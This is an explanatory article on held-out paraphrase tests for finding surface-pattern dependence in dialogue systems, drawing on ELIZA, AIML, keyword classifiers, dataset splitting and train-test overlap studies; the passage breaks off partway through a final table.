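# Held-Out Paraphrase Tests for Surface-Pattern Dependence in Dialogue Systems

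## What the test measures and why ordinary test sets miss it

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or speech, such as a bank's customer service chatbot or a phone's voice assistant. In a held-out paraphrase test, testers reword requests that the system should handle, using wordings that appear nowhere in the material its developers built it from, and count how often it still responds correctly.

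Testers use held-out paraphrase tests to find surface-pattern dependence, a fault in which the system's output depends on certain words, word orders or sentence shapes rather than on the meaning of the input. A bot that answers "I have a cold" with a weather forecast, because the message contains "cold", has this fault. The fault is easy to overlook because the same bot answers "Will it be cold tomorrow?" correctly.

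### From message to response

The simplest dialogue systems, such as ELIZA (1966), use hand-written rules to send a certain reply or carry out a certain action when a message contains certain words.

Later developers replaced the rules with components that learn from labelled examples. Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, describe the usual arrangement as a pipeline in which one component interprets the message, the next tracks the conversation, a third chooses an action and the last puts it into words. If the message is "Book me a flight to Oslo on Friday", an intent classifier picks the intent, or kind of request, from a fixed list, in this case booking a flight. A slot filler finds the details the request needs, called slots, and their slot values, here "Oslo" for the destination and "Friday" for the date. A state tracker maintains the dialogue state,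 which is all the slot values the user has settled up to a given turn. If the user then says "Make that Saturday", the state becomes Oslo and Saturday. A response generator then writes the reply.

Researchers usually score state trackers by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns where every slot in the dialogue state is correct. A tracker that gets the first turn right but still has Friday after the second scores 50 percent, even though three of its four slot values are correct.

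Developers often produce the training examples for these components from a template, which is a sentence with gaps to fill. For example, filling "Book a flight to [city]" from a list of 200 cities produces 200 sentences that differ only in the city.

In the late 2010s researchers began to train the components jointly, according to the history of customer-service bots in *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025). One neural network can now do the work of all four, a design that *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes alongside the older pipeline. Current assistants also call tools, meaning that a language model issues commands to other software, such as a shop's order database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates such a shop, where an assistant can cancel pending orders or return delivered ones.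 It checks whether the assistant's replies contain the necessary information and whether the database ends up correct. Customers can ask for the same cancellation in many ways, and the database should look the same after each.

### A bot that passes its own test

Suppose a shop's developer writes a bot with one rule: if a message contains the words "cancel" and "order", cancel the customer's order. The developer writes ten test requests, and a colleague who does not know the rule rewords each of them. Every customer in the test has one open order, number 4417, for a kettle bought today that has not shipped. Cancelling it is therefore the right response to all twenty messages.

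| | Developer's request | Colleague's paraphrase | Does the bot cancel after the paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancel my order. | I don't want it any more. | No, neither word |
| 2 | Please cancel my order. | Please call off my order. | No, "order" only |
| 3 | I want to cancel my order. | There's an order on my account that I need you to cancel. | Yes |
| 4 | Can you cancel my order? | Any chance you could cancel that order for me? | Yes |
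| 5 | I'd like to cancel the order for the kettle. | I'd like to cancel the kettle. | No, "cancel" only |
| 6 | I need to cancel order 4417. | Please stop 4417 before it ships. | No, neither word |
| 7 | Cancel the order I placed today. | Don't send what I bought today. | No, neither word |
| 8 | Could you cancel my last order, please? | My last order: would you cancel it? | Yes |
| 9 | My order was a mistake, please cancel it. | I never meant to place that order, so please cancel it. | Yes |
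| 10 | Go ahead and cancel the kettle order. | Please don't send the kettle after all. | No, neither word |

All ten of the developer's requests contain both words, so the bot scores 10 out of 10 on them. It scores 4 out of 10 on the paraphrases.

In these tests, a paraphrase is a rewording that calls for the same correct response as the original in the same context. "I don't want it any more" is a paraphrase of "Cancel my order" only while the kettle is still in the warehouse. After delivery, the same words would be a request to return it. Researchers adapt the definition to the system they are testing. For state trackers, *Know Thy Strengths* (2021) counts any rewording that leaves the dialogue state unchanged. For tool-calling agents, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) has a language model reword each request with the same meaning and tells it not to change places, names, numbers or dates. Some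 rewordings don't qualify. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) lists "are the roads snowy" as a machine-made variation on "are the roads icy", but a driver may need a different answer to each.

A held-out paraphrase is one whose wording the developers have kept out of the system's rules, training data and tuning. The colleague's ten sentences are no longer held out once the developer reads them and revises the rule. A bot that cancels on any of five expressions ("cancel", "call off", "stop", "don't send" and "don't want") would get all ten right but would still be a keyword bot.

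The accuracy gap is accuracy on the original wordings minus accuracy on their paraphrases, here 100 minus 40, or 60 percentage points. Consistent accuracy is the share of items that the system gets right in both wordings, here 40 percent. A system with six right answers in each column has no accuracy gap, but its consistent accuracy may be as low as 20 percent if the right answers fall in different rows. Testers also need to know the repeat agreement, which is how often a system gives the same output when they run the identical input again. For the shop bot it is 100 percent. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may respond differently to the same request on two runs, and a tester could easily attribute the difference to a rewording.

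The bot also cancels the order when a customer writes "Don't cancel my order". None of the twenty messages could expose this defect, because all twenty customers want to cancel. The new message is a meaning-changing edit of the first request, because a small change in wording changes the correct response.

### Why the first score hid the fault

The developer's score of 10 out of 10 accurately measured how often the bot handles cancellations in the developer's own phrasing, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast for customers. The developer had "cancel" and "order" in mind when writing both the rule and the test, so another hundred requests from the developer would probably have confirmed the score.

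*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small example, a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training pictures and the ordinary test pictures equally well, so no score on those pictures can show which rule the network uses.

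Dialogue datasets can have the same problem because of how researchers collect them. Many come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online and here play the customer. *RADDLE* (2020), a benchmark for dialogue systems, criticizes this approach because the workers follow template instructions and the data assume a "perfect" user who is always precise and unambiguous. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks and found that workers picked up patterns from the examples in their instructions, which can make models look better than they are. If developers then split such a dataset at random, the same patterns appear in both the training and test portions.

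Having the same writers in the training and test data inflates scores much more on some datasets than on others. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) compared random splits with splits in which the test writers had contributed nothing to the training data. On one question-answering dataset, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of unseen writers. On a far larger dataset of sentence pairs, the differences were under 5 points, and accuracy was sometimes higher for unseen writers. Neither dataset consists of dialogue.

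Live bots provide more direct evidence. In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) trained intent classifiers for a mattress shop, a fitness-supplement shop and a gaming site on requests that in-house experts had written in imitation of customers. They tested the classifiers on the first messages that real customers sent over 15 days. On requests that the bots supported, the best classifier for each business got 73.5, 84.0 and 66.5 percent right, whereas earlier work on mostly crowdsourced datasets had reported averages above 90. Some of the errors closely resemble the shop bot's. For "20 % discount available on emi" (EMI is payment by instalments), all four commercial and open-source platforms tested chose the instalment intent instead of the offers intent. Wording accounts for only part of the shortfall, though. The real messages also contained slang and spelling mistakes, and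 the people who labelled them agreed on the intent only 73 to 80 percent of the time.

Guichard, Ruane and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Robustness of Conversational Agents using Paraphrases*, offer a cleaner comparison. They trained an airline bot on ten requests for each of six intents, all from one public survey. The bot recognised eight of ten new cancellation requests from the same survey. When they replaced words in the training requests with synonyms, it recognised 55 percent of the resulting cancellation requests, and only 26 percent when the synonyms were informal. It mistook many requests to "delete" or "invalidate" a flight for bookings. Guichard and colleagues concede that those words are debatable synonyms, and few customers would type "nix" or "scrub". The size of the drop therefore matters less than the fact that the new survey requests gave little sign of it.

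Tests of tool-calling assistants can have a newer kind of shared source, because a language model now often plays the customer too. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested one assistant, the 2024 model GPT-4o, on the shop tasks of *τ-bench* and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. The study then used people from the United States as customers. With them, the assistant succeeded 31 percent of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and 39 percent of the time on tasks it had completed 60 percent of the time in simulation. The simulated customers were also more polite and asked more questions than the human ones, so the study does not isolate the effect of wording, but it shows that simulation can either underestimate or overestimate how well an assistant does with people.

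Testing with real users from the start would avoid much of this. But as Nakano and colleagues point out, it is slow and expensive, and users can type anything, so developers rely on test sets they can assemble themselves.

### Rewording and other kinds of variation

The shop bot also misses "cancle my order" and, over the telephone, "counsel my order", but for different reasons. In the first case, the customer mistyped the word that the rule requires. A spelling corrector would fix that but leave the paraphrase score at 4 out of 10. In the second, the customer said the right words, but the speech recogniser transcribed them incorrectly. "Do you repair kettles?" is a different kind of case because the bot can't handle that request, and the correct response is to say so.

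These distinctions matter because systems can handle one kind of variation well and another badly. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) varied flight requests such as "book a flight from San Jose to NYC" in seven ways. Its classifier, which used Google's 2018 language model BERT, identified the intent of 97.9 percent of the original requests and 97.4 percent of misspelled ones ("book a flite"), but only 77.8 percent of restructured ones ("can you book me a flight") and 76.8 percent of those with synonyms ("reserve a flight"). Both restructuring and synonyms count as paraphrase here. Misspellings did more harm to slot labeling, lowering the score from 94.5 to 86.5 out of 100, while restructuring lowered it only to 89.8. This is probably because misspellings also affected city names and other slot values, which the paraphrasers were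 told to leave unchanged.

Speech adds its own errors. In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) tested another BERT model on conversations about topics such as trains and restaurants, using a score that penalises both missed and spurious labels. The model scored 93.4 on the original text, 88.5 on paraphrases and 82.4 on text converted to synthetic speech and back. It scored 65.2 on 240 requests that real people spoke in their own words. The researchers checked the errors on these spoken requests by hand and attributed 44 percent to varied language, 29 percent to features of speech and 25 percent to noise, with a quarter of the errors having more than one cause. A low score on real speech is therefore not enough by itself to show that a system depends on surface patterns.

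In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), Larson, Mahendran and colleagues trained a classifier that chose correctly among 150 intents 96.9 percent of the time but recognised only 40.3 percent of requests on unfamiliar topics that matched none of those intents. Rewording the supported requests would not have revealed this weakness.

### What a pass would show about "understanding"

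If a system does as well on held-out paraphrases as on the original wordings, its correct responses don't depend on those wordings, at least across the range of rewordings tested. This result is useful but fairly narrow, because a bot that cancels the order after every message would also score 10 out of 10 in both columns of the table. To rule out such a bot, testers have to add requests with other intents and edits that change the meaning, such as "Don't cancel my order".

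Arora and colleagues inferred from their classifiers' mistakes that the systems did not seem to be "understanding" language, but a good score would not be enough to show that a system does understand it. A pass on held-out paraphrases rules out one shortcut, reliance on the familiar wordings, but subtler ones may remain, such as a cue that the originals and the paraphrases happen to share. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story about rats that appeared to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Adapting a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down in 1903 for the study of animals, they argue that a network should not be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain the result.

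Philosophers disagree about whether a system that used no such shortcuts would understand language, and an accuracy score is compatible with either view. A failure also proves little on its own, since someone who understands English but has never seen the verb "nix" might not know what "nix my flight" means.

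## How rules and training tie responses to wording

Some dialogue systems depend on wording because their developers wrote rules about particular words. Others learn this dependence from training examples that mostly use the same few words. Rules are easier to trace. For example, a person can apply ELIZA's rules by hand to work out its reply to a given sentence.

### ELIZA, one step at a time

ELIZA was a program for typed conversation that ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its author, Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how it worked and printed its best-known script, a list of keywords and rules that made it respond roughly like a psychotherapist. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me." With the printed script, ELIZA handles it in four steps:

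1. It looks up each word in the script's keyword list, from left to right, and replaces "I" and "me" with "you" on the way. The sentence becomes "YOU KNOW EVERYBODY LAUGHED AT YOU".
2. It compares the ranks of the keywords it has found. "Everybody" has rank 2 and "I" has no rank, which counts as 0, so "everybody" goes to the top of a list called the keystack.
3. It splits the sentence with a decomposition rule belonging to the top keyword. This one fits any number of words, then "everyone", "everybody", "nobody" or "noone", then any number of words. The parts are "YOU KNOW", "EVERYBODY" and "LAUGHED AT YOU".
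4. It builds a reply with a reassembly rule. The first on the list is "REALLY" followed by the second part, so ELIZA types "REALLY, EVERYBODY". The next time this pattern fits, ELIZA moves on to the next rule, which would give "SURELY NOT EVERYBODY".

Without ranks, ELIZA would choose "I" because it comes first, and would just repeat the sentence back. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who talk in universals usually have a specific person or event in mind. That reasoning seems sensible and applies equally to someone who says the whole office laughed, but the script contains nothing about offices. The table gives the reply the printed script would produce if each message opened a new conversation.

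| Message | Deciding keyword | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| I know everybody laughed at me. | everybody | REALLY, EVERYBODY |
| I know the whole office laughed at me. | I | YOU SAY YOU KNOW THE WHOLE OFFICE LAUGHED AT YOU |
| The whole office laughed at me. | none | I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY |
| Everybody laughed at me, I was humiliated. | everybody | REALLY, EVERYBODY |
| I was humiliated, everybody laughed at me. | was | WERE YOU REALLY |
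| Not everybody laughed at me. | everybody | REALLY, EVERYBODY |

The same person could have written the first three messages about the same incident. The fourth and fifth differ only in the order of their clauses, but ELIZA discards everything after a comma once it has found a keyword, so it never reaches "everybody" in the fifth. In the last row, the reply stays the same even though the edit changes the message's meaning.

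When ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints either a remark that suits almost anything, such as "PLEASE GO ON", or a reply based on something the user said earlier. It draws these replies from reworked copies of the user's sentences, which it stores whenever "my" is the top keyword. In the paper's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA outputs a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend the user mentioned near the start. It produced this perceptive-sounding question because "bullies" was not in its keyword list.

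Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. He acknowledged that hiding ELIZA's lack of understanding had been a main objective so far, and argued that a practical system would have to reveal it instead. A pleasant conversation is therefore poor evidence of understanding, so testers have to decide beforehand what the right reply to each message is.

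### Writing down more wordings

One remedy is to write more rules. Chatbot authors can write them in bulk using a format called AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language). *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, by AIML's creator, Wallace, describes a bot that had about 41,000 rules and won a contest for the most human-like program in 2000 and 2001.

Each AIML rule pairs a pattern with a reply, which AIML calls a "template" (unrelated to the sentence frames that developers use to produce examples). A pattern consists of words and wildcards such as *, which stands for one or more words. The pattern must match the whole message. To match the word "mother" anywhere in a sentence, as ELIZA does, an author needs four patterns: one for the word alone and one each for the start, middle and end of a message.

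Authors handle paraphrases with the "srai" tag, which turns one message into another and runs the matching again. For example, an author can use srai to send the pattern "DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS" to "WHO IS *". If someone types "Do you know who Socrates is?", the bot converts this to "Who is Socrates?" and gives the answer stored for that question. The same tag can send "hi", "howdy" and "hola" to "hello".

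"Have you any idea who Socrates is?" means the same, but it matches neither pattern. Unless the author has written a rule for that wording too, the message matches only the rule whose pattern is a lone *, and the bot picks a line at random, such as "What's your sign?" The first srai rule doesn't help with the second wording, because it only replaces one string of words with another.

Wallace concedes that people are "notoriously bad at predicting which patterns will be activated" and recommends working from logs of real conversations instead. Bot authors look for messages that matched only through a wildcard and write replies to the most common ones first. This works better than one might expect because people repeat themselves. About 2,000 words accounted for 95 percent of the first words that people typed to the bot, and on average just under two different words followed each of them, although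 Wallace notes that "I" and "you" have many possible successors. A log contains only wordings that somebody has already used, so a new wording still gets the random line.

ChatScript, another language for chatbot rules, lets an author cover many wordings with lists of related words, called concepts. Wilcox and Wilcox (2013), in *Making it Real*, give a rule that replies "You are obviously not a vegan." It applies when a statement contains "I", an expression for liking or eating, and a kind of meat, in any order, and no negative word such as "not" or "never". The lists contain five expressions for liking, six for eating and six kinds of meat, so the rule covers 66 combinations (11 × 6), not counting verb forms such as "loved".

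The rule still misses "I could live on bacon", because bacon isn't on the meat list. It also matches "I hate people who eat chicken", so the program would tell that user they are obviously not a vegan. Wilcox and Wilcox describe this as a trade-off that rule authors can't escape, because general patterns sometimes match inputs they shouldn't and specific patterns sometimes miss inputs they should match. They put a sample input above each rule, which the software can use to test the rule automatically. This is a good way to catch coding mistakes, but the person who wrote the pattern also wrote the sample input, as with the shop bot's first ten requests.

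### How training reaches the same result

A trained intent classifier can depend on the word "cancel" as heavily as a hand-written rule does. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

A bag-of-words classifier might be used to decide whether a customer wants to cancel an order or track one. It ignores word order and registers only which words a message contains. Each word has a weight. The classifier adds the weights of the words in the message to a fixed starting score and converts the total, s, into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s) that the customer wants to cancel. A total of 0 gives 50 percent, positive totals favour cancelling, and negative totals favour tracking.

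Training starts with all these numbers at zero and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a penalty for giving the correct intent a low probability. The loss for each example is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. At the start, the model gives the correct intent a probability of 50 percent on every example, so the average loss is 0.69.

Suppose the developers have 100 examples of each intent, and "cancel" appears in 98 of the cancellation requests and none of the tracking requests. If the starting score is −3, the weight of "cancel" is 6, and every other word has a weight of zero, a message with "cancel" scores 3 and any other message scores −3. The classifier assigns a 95 percent probability to cancellation in the first case and to tracking in the second. The average loss drops to 0.08, and the classifier gets 198 of the 200 examples right using one word.

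Other words could help too, but training now barely changes their weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights of the words in each example in proportion to the error, which is the difference between the predicted probability and the right answer. The error is 0.5 at the start. Once "cancel" has a weight of 6, the error on requests containing it is about 0.05, so the weights of other useful words in those requests change only a tenth as much as they would have at the start. The weight of a word that never occurs in the examples doesn't change at all.

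Suppose further training gives "please" a small positive weight and "ships" a small negative one, because customers who are tracking an order often ask when it ships. "Stop" never occurred in the examples and stays at zero. A paraphrase then changes the predicted intent:

| | Please cancel my order. | Please stop my order before it ships. |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −3 | −3 |
| please | +0.5 | +0.5 |
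| cancel | +6 | absent |
| stop | absent | 0 |
| ships | absent | −1 |
| all other words | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Probability of cancelling | 97% | 3% |

The classifier is worse than ELIZA in one respect, because it always chooses an intent from its list, while ELIZA gives a vague reply when it finds no keyword. Developers often have a bot ask the customer to rephrase when the probability is low, but here the wrong intent gets 97 percent and would pass such a check. The airline bot that Guichard and colleagues tested similarly mistook requests to "delete" a flight for bookings. If "don't" has a weight of zero, the example classifier also cancels after "Please don't cancel my order", again with 97 percent probability.

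Neural networks that take word order into account could represent a much better rule than this. But the 200 examples don't require one, just as Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons didn't require a network to use shape.

A classifier relies more on one word when the examples are more uniform. If only 60 of the 100 cancellation requests contained "cancel", no combination of starting score and weight for that word could bring the average loss below 0.42. Any further reduction would have to come from other words.

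### Where the uniform wording comes from

The usual way of collecting dialogue data encourages figures like 98 out of 100. A crowd worker might be told, "You want to cancel your order. Ask the assistant to do this." The quickest way to earn the fee is to type "I want to cancel my order", and the next worker will probably type much the same.

*RADDLE* bases its criticism of template instructions on how the data were collected and on earlier research into how people talk. It does not report how many words were copied. Parmar and colleagues traced patterns to the instructions given to workers, which is consistent with this criticism, although their benchmarks covered language understanding more broadly.

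Workers can vary their wording. When RADDLE asked workers to paraphrase existing messages, one rewrote "Entrance fee is not an issue" as "I don't have a problem paying the entrance fee." So the instructions are probably a large part of the problem. Instructions that describe a situation, such as finding an unused kettle in the cupboard just after ordering one, would probably produce more varied requests. Some of those would be hard to label, however, because a worker might ask to change the order instead of cancelling it.

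### What pretraining changes

Developers now usually start with a model already trained to predict words in a huge amount of general text (pretraining), then train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning).

Pretraining gives words that occur in similar surroundings similar internal representations, so what the classifier learns about "cancel" partly carries over to words like "stop". In the example above, suppose "stop" gets 60 percent of the weight of "cancel", or 3.6. The total for "Please stop my order before it ships" rises from −3.5 to 0.1, and the classifier now labels it a cancellation, with a probability of 52 percent. But "Will the courier stop at my door?" now scores 0.6, so the classifier wrongly labels it a cancellation too. Models such as BERT reduce errors like this by computing each word's representation from the words around it, so "stop" has a different representation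 in a question about couriers than in a request about orders.

But the fine-tuning examples haven't changed. "Cancel" still appears in 98 of the 100 cancellation requests, so relying on it still reduces the loss very effectively. And a customer who writes "I don't want it any more" has used no word that resembles "cancel".

RADDLE offers some evidence on how much pretraining helps. It compared three systems, each with only 50 training examples per topic, on conversations about attractions, trains, hotels and restaurants. Joint goal accuracy fell from 14.2 percent on the original wordings to 6.8 percent on paraphrases for DAMD, a set of neural components without language-model pretraining. It fell from 40.5 to 31.4 percent for OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and from 53.2 to 40.3 percent for SOLOIST, a similar model with additional pretraining on dialogues.

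DAMD therefore lost about half of its accuracy, and the two pretrained models lost about a quarter of theirs. Pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because DAMD also has a different design and scored poorly to begin with. Comparing GPT-2 with SOLOIST better isolates the effect of dialogue pretraining, since RADDLE treats GPT-2 as SOLOIST without that pretraining. Dialogue pretraining raised accuracy on both wordings but did not reduce the share lost to paraphrasing. Unfamiliar names are unlikely to explain the losses, because the paraphrasers had to keep the slot values unchanged. However, GPT-2 and SOLOIST are tiny by current standards, and 50 examples is very little training data.

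### Reading a rule and inferring a learned dependence

Anyone who reads ELIZA's script can see that the rule for "everybody" covers four words, so "the whole office" will not trigger it. People can still study the program this way sixty years later. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes recovering a printout of it from an MIT archive. The team could tell from reading the printout that this version had no keystack, and so differed slightly from the program in the 1966 paper.

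Even when a program runs on written rules, reading them does not always show whether it will work. Lane and colleagues did not know whether the recovered program worked until they rebuilt and ran it, and it crashed on the first message because of one missing zero. Large rule sets are even harder to follow by reading. The 41,000 rules that Wallace describes can call one another through srai, sometimes in an endless loop.

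A developer can also read the weights of a bag-of-words classifier. If "cancel" had a weight of 6 and every other word had a weight near zero, the developer would see that the classifier depended heavily on that one word. A neural network has no single weight that shows a word's effect. Even the smaller of the two original BERT models has about 110 million weights, and a single word affects the output through many of them, so testers usually have to infer the dependence from how the system responds.

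A single failed paraphrase can have several explanations. If the example classifier gets "Please stop my order before it ships" wrong, a tester can't tell from that result alone whether the cause was the absence of "cancel" or the presence of "ships". Two more messages help to separate these explanations. The classifier gives "Please cancel my order before it ships" a 92 percent probability of cancelling and "Please stop my order" 8 percent, so the absence of "cancel" matters far more than the presence of "ships".

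## Keeping paraphrases of test items out of training

A paraphrase can expose a system's dependence on familiar wording only if the paraphrase is unfamiliar to the system. Testers therefore have to decide which sentences to keep out of training, and some ways of holding out a wording are much stricter than others.

### How much to keep out

Suppose a test contains the cancellation request "I don't want the kettle any more, thanks anyway." The table lists what developers might exclude from training because of it, from the weakest rule to the strongest. A seed sentence is one that writers or a program reword to produce more examples.

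| Kept out of training | A sentence that the rule removes |
|---|---|
| The exact string | I don't want the kettle any more, thanks anyway. |
| Near-duplicates | I don't want the kettle anymore, thanks anyway. |
| All wordings from the same template or seed sentence | I don't want the pair of garden chairs any more, thanks anyway. |
| All wordings by the same writer | Please call off my order, thanks anyway. |
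| All output of the same paraphrase generator, if a program wrote the test request | Anything else that program produced |

The exact-string rule is weak because deleting one space from a test item is enough to evade it. This writer seems to end cancellations with "thanks anyway", so a classifier trained on the writer's other cancellations could get the test request right from those two words. The writer rule prevents this, though it may look excessive.

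Geva and colleagues also tested whether the unseen writers in the comparison above had written harder questions. They moved 10 to 30 percent of one writer's questions from the test set into training. On two question-answering datasets, accuracy on that writer's questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliar style was probably the main obstacle. On the much larger dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy hardly changed. They recommend using different writers for training and test data. Programs that reword sentences also produce recurring patterns, which is why the table includes its last rule.

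### Splitting by source

Developers often split a dataset at random, one sentence at a time. If each seed sentence has five wordings and 20 percent of all sentences go into the test set, the chance that the other four wordings of a test sentence are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. Nearly every test sentence therefore has a paraphrase in the training set.

A grouped split avoids this by keeping sentences from one source together:

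1. Record where each sentence came from, such as its template, seed sentence or writer.
2. Put all sentences from one source into one cluster, and merge clusters that contain nearly identical sentences.
3. Assign whole clusters at random to training, validation (the data used for tuning) or test, while making sure that every intent has clusters in both training and test.
4. Add any machine-made rewordings after the split, and only to the training data.

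For the shop bot, with templates as the sources, the result might look like this:

| Template | Intent | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel my [item] order. | Cancel | Training |
| Please call off the [item]. | Cancel | Training |
| I don't want the [item] any more. | Cancel | Test |
| Where is my [item]? | Track | Training |
| Has the [item] left yet? | Track | Test |

The training data include examples of both intents but none of the test templates. If developers put every cancellation request in the test set, the classifier would have no examples of cancelling to learn from. It would fail on original wordings and paraphrases alike, so the test couldn't measure the effect of wording. The training data therefore always contain paraphrases of the test requests in the broad sense, because "Cancel my kettle order" and "I don't want the kettle any more" call for the same response. They should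 not contain wordings from the same source as the test paraphrases.

When testers reword an existing test request, they should keep the original out of training as well. Otherwise the accuracy gap partly measures how well the system has memorized the original.

A single seed sentence can have a large cluster of paraphrases. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023) used ten intents with three seed sentences each. One round of collection called for 13 responses per seed, each with five paraphrases, for a total of 1,950 sentences. A grouped split of such data could put two seeds per intent in training and one in the test set, each with its paraphrases.

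Holding out writers as well as seeds means discarding many sentences. Suppose ten people each reword all 30 seeds once. Every writer has worked on every seed, so merging all sentences that share a seed or a writer would leave a single cluster of 300. Developers can instead reserve ten seeds and two writers for the test. That gives 20 test sentences (10 × 2) and 160 training sentences (20 × 8), but they must discard the other 120.

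*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives an example of the fourth step. The paper splits its data first, then doubles the training portion by swapping one phrase per sentence, such as "eventually" for "sooner or later". This order keeps machine-made rewordings of test sentences out of training, but it does not help with sentences that were already paraphrases of each other before the split.

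Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, applied a grouped split, which holds out whole groups of phrases, to a classifier that judges how urgent a patient's message is. The messages are in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A program wraps each seed phrase in greetings, time expressions and closing lines, and it turned one phrase about a fever and a rash into 446 messages. The evaluation set has 17,942 messages but only nine distinct sentences. Four of the nine belong to the most urgent class, so a classifier that consistently misreads one of them misses about a quarter of that class. Worse, in an earlier version of the dataset, every message in one of the evaluation sets used a phrase that was also in training. A file accompanying the data had recorded this from the start, but nobody had read that field.

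### Copied conversations in chat datasets

Some widely used dialogue datasets fail even the exact-string rule. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, examined two datasets used to train and test chatbots for general conversation. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations from websites for English learners, and OpenSubtitles contains film subtitles.

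They treated each utterance as a collection of words, ignoring order, and defined the overlap ratio of two utterances u and v as

R(u, v) = 2 × |u ∩ v| / (|u| + |v|)

where |u| and |v| are the numbers of words in each and |u ∩ v| is the number they have in common. For "Cancel my order" and "Please cancel my order", the ratio is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4), or 0.86. It is 1 for identical utterances and 0 for utterances with no word in common.

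A sample in these datasets has a context c, which is what one speaker said, and a response r. The overlap of two samples is the smaller of their two ratios:

R(x, x′) = min{R(c, c′), R(r, r′)}

Taking the minimum prevents false alarms. For example, two exchanges that both open with "Hello" have a context ratio of 1, but if the replies have no words in common, the overlap of the samples is 0. A test sample's overlap with the training data is the maximum of R(x, x′) over all training samples, so one close match gives it a high value.

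By this measure, 23.15 percent of test samples in DailyDialog and 34.49 percent in the version of OpenSubtitles that Wen and colleagues examined were identical to training samples. They suspect that different websites had published the same DailyDialog conversations. In OpenSubtitles, different versions of a film could have separate catalogue numbers. For example, the Korean film *My Sassy Girl* and its American remake share much of their dialogue but counted as unrelated films.

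To measure the effect, they trained T5-small, a small language model from Google, and scored its replies by BLEU-2. This score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many words and two-word sequences a reply has in common with the reply in the dataset. They then removed test samples with an overlap above 0.80 and scored the model again:

| Dataset | BLEU-2 on the original test set | BLEU-2 after deduplication |
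|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | about 34 | about 8 |
| OpenSubtitles | about 15 | about 3 |

Memorisation explains a drop of this size much better than a difference in difficulty does, though the remaining samples might have been harder. Given "Nice to see you, Patrick", the model replied "Bob! I hear your team won the match." The input didn't mention Bob or a match, but the same exchange was in the training data. A sensible reply can have few words in common with the one in the dataset, so a BLEU-2 score of 8 does not mean that the chatbot is hopeless.

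The copies also made published results hard to compare. On OpenSubtitles, the score was still rising after 1,000 passes through the training data, so a model's result depended partly on when its developers stopped training. Two papers from 2021 had reported scores of 9.8 and 32.6 on this dataset.

Deleting the copies from the test set would have left too little to test on, so Wen and colleagues rebuilt both datasets. They compared whole conversations in DailyDialog and whole films in OpenSubtitles. Where two overlapped too much, they removed one, until no such pairs remained. They then made a new split. On the cleaned data, AdaLabel and DialogBERT, two recent systems whose developers had reported better results than standard models, scored below T5-small and GPT-2 in BLEU-2.

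Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, found that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues and 101 of the 1,000 validation dialogues in the original DailyDialog split had exact copies in training. Their test-set figure of 13.4 percent is lower than the 2022 study's 23.15 percent at least partly because they counted only whole dialogues that matched, while the 2022 study counted single exchanges. They removed the copies but note that subtler leakage through writing style remains.

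Programs that generate data can produce duplicates when they run out of new combinations. Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022), in *StepGame*, found such overlap in bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks built from simple artificial stories. In bAbI's task on relative positions, 23.2 percent of the test samples also appeared in training. For its route-finding task, they compared only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and found 80.2 percent of the test combinations in the training data. Models had scored close to 100 percent on both tasks.

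Shi and colleagues built a replacement with more names and longer chains of positions. Stories with a single relation allow only 10,400 combinations, while those with two allow more than 23 million. In their dataset, 1.09 percent of the test combinations also appeared in training, all from single-relation stories. However, they counted the combinations before turning them into sentences, and they describe no separate templates for the test set. Their dataset therefore tests new situations more than new wordings.

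### Paraphrases that share no words

Wen, Luo and Mou's overlap ratio works well for finding copies but badly for finding paraphrases. Compare "Cancel my order" with three other messages:

| Message | Words in common | Overlap ratio | Same correct response? |
|---|---|---|---|
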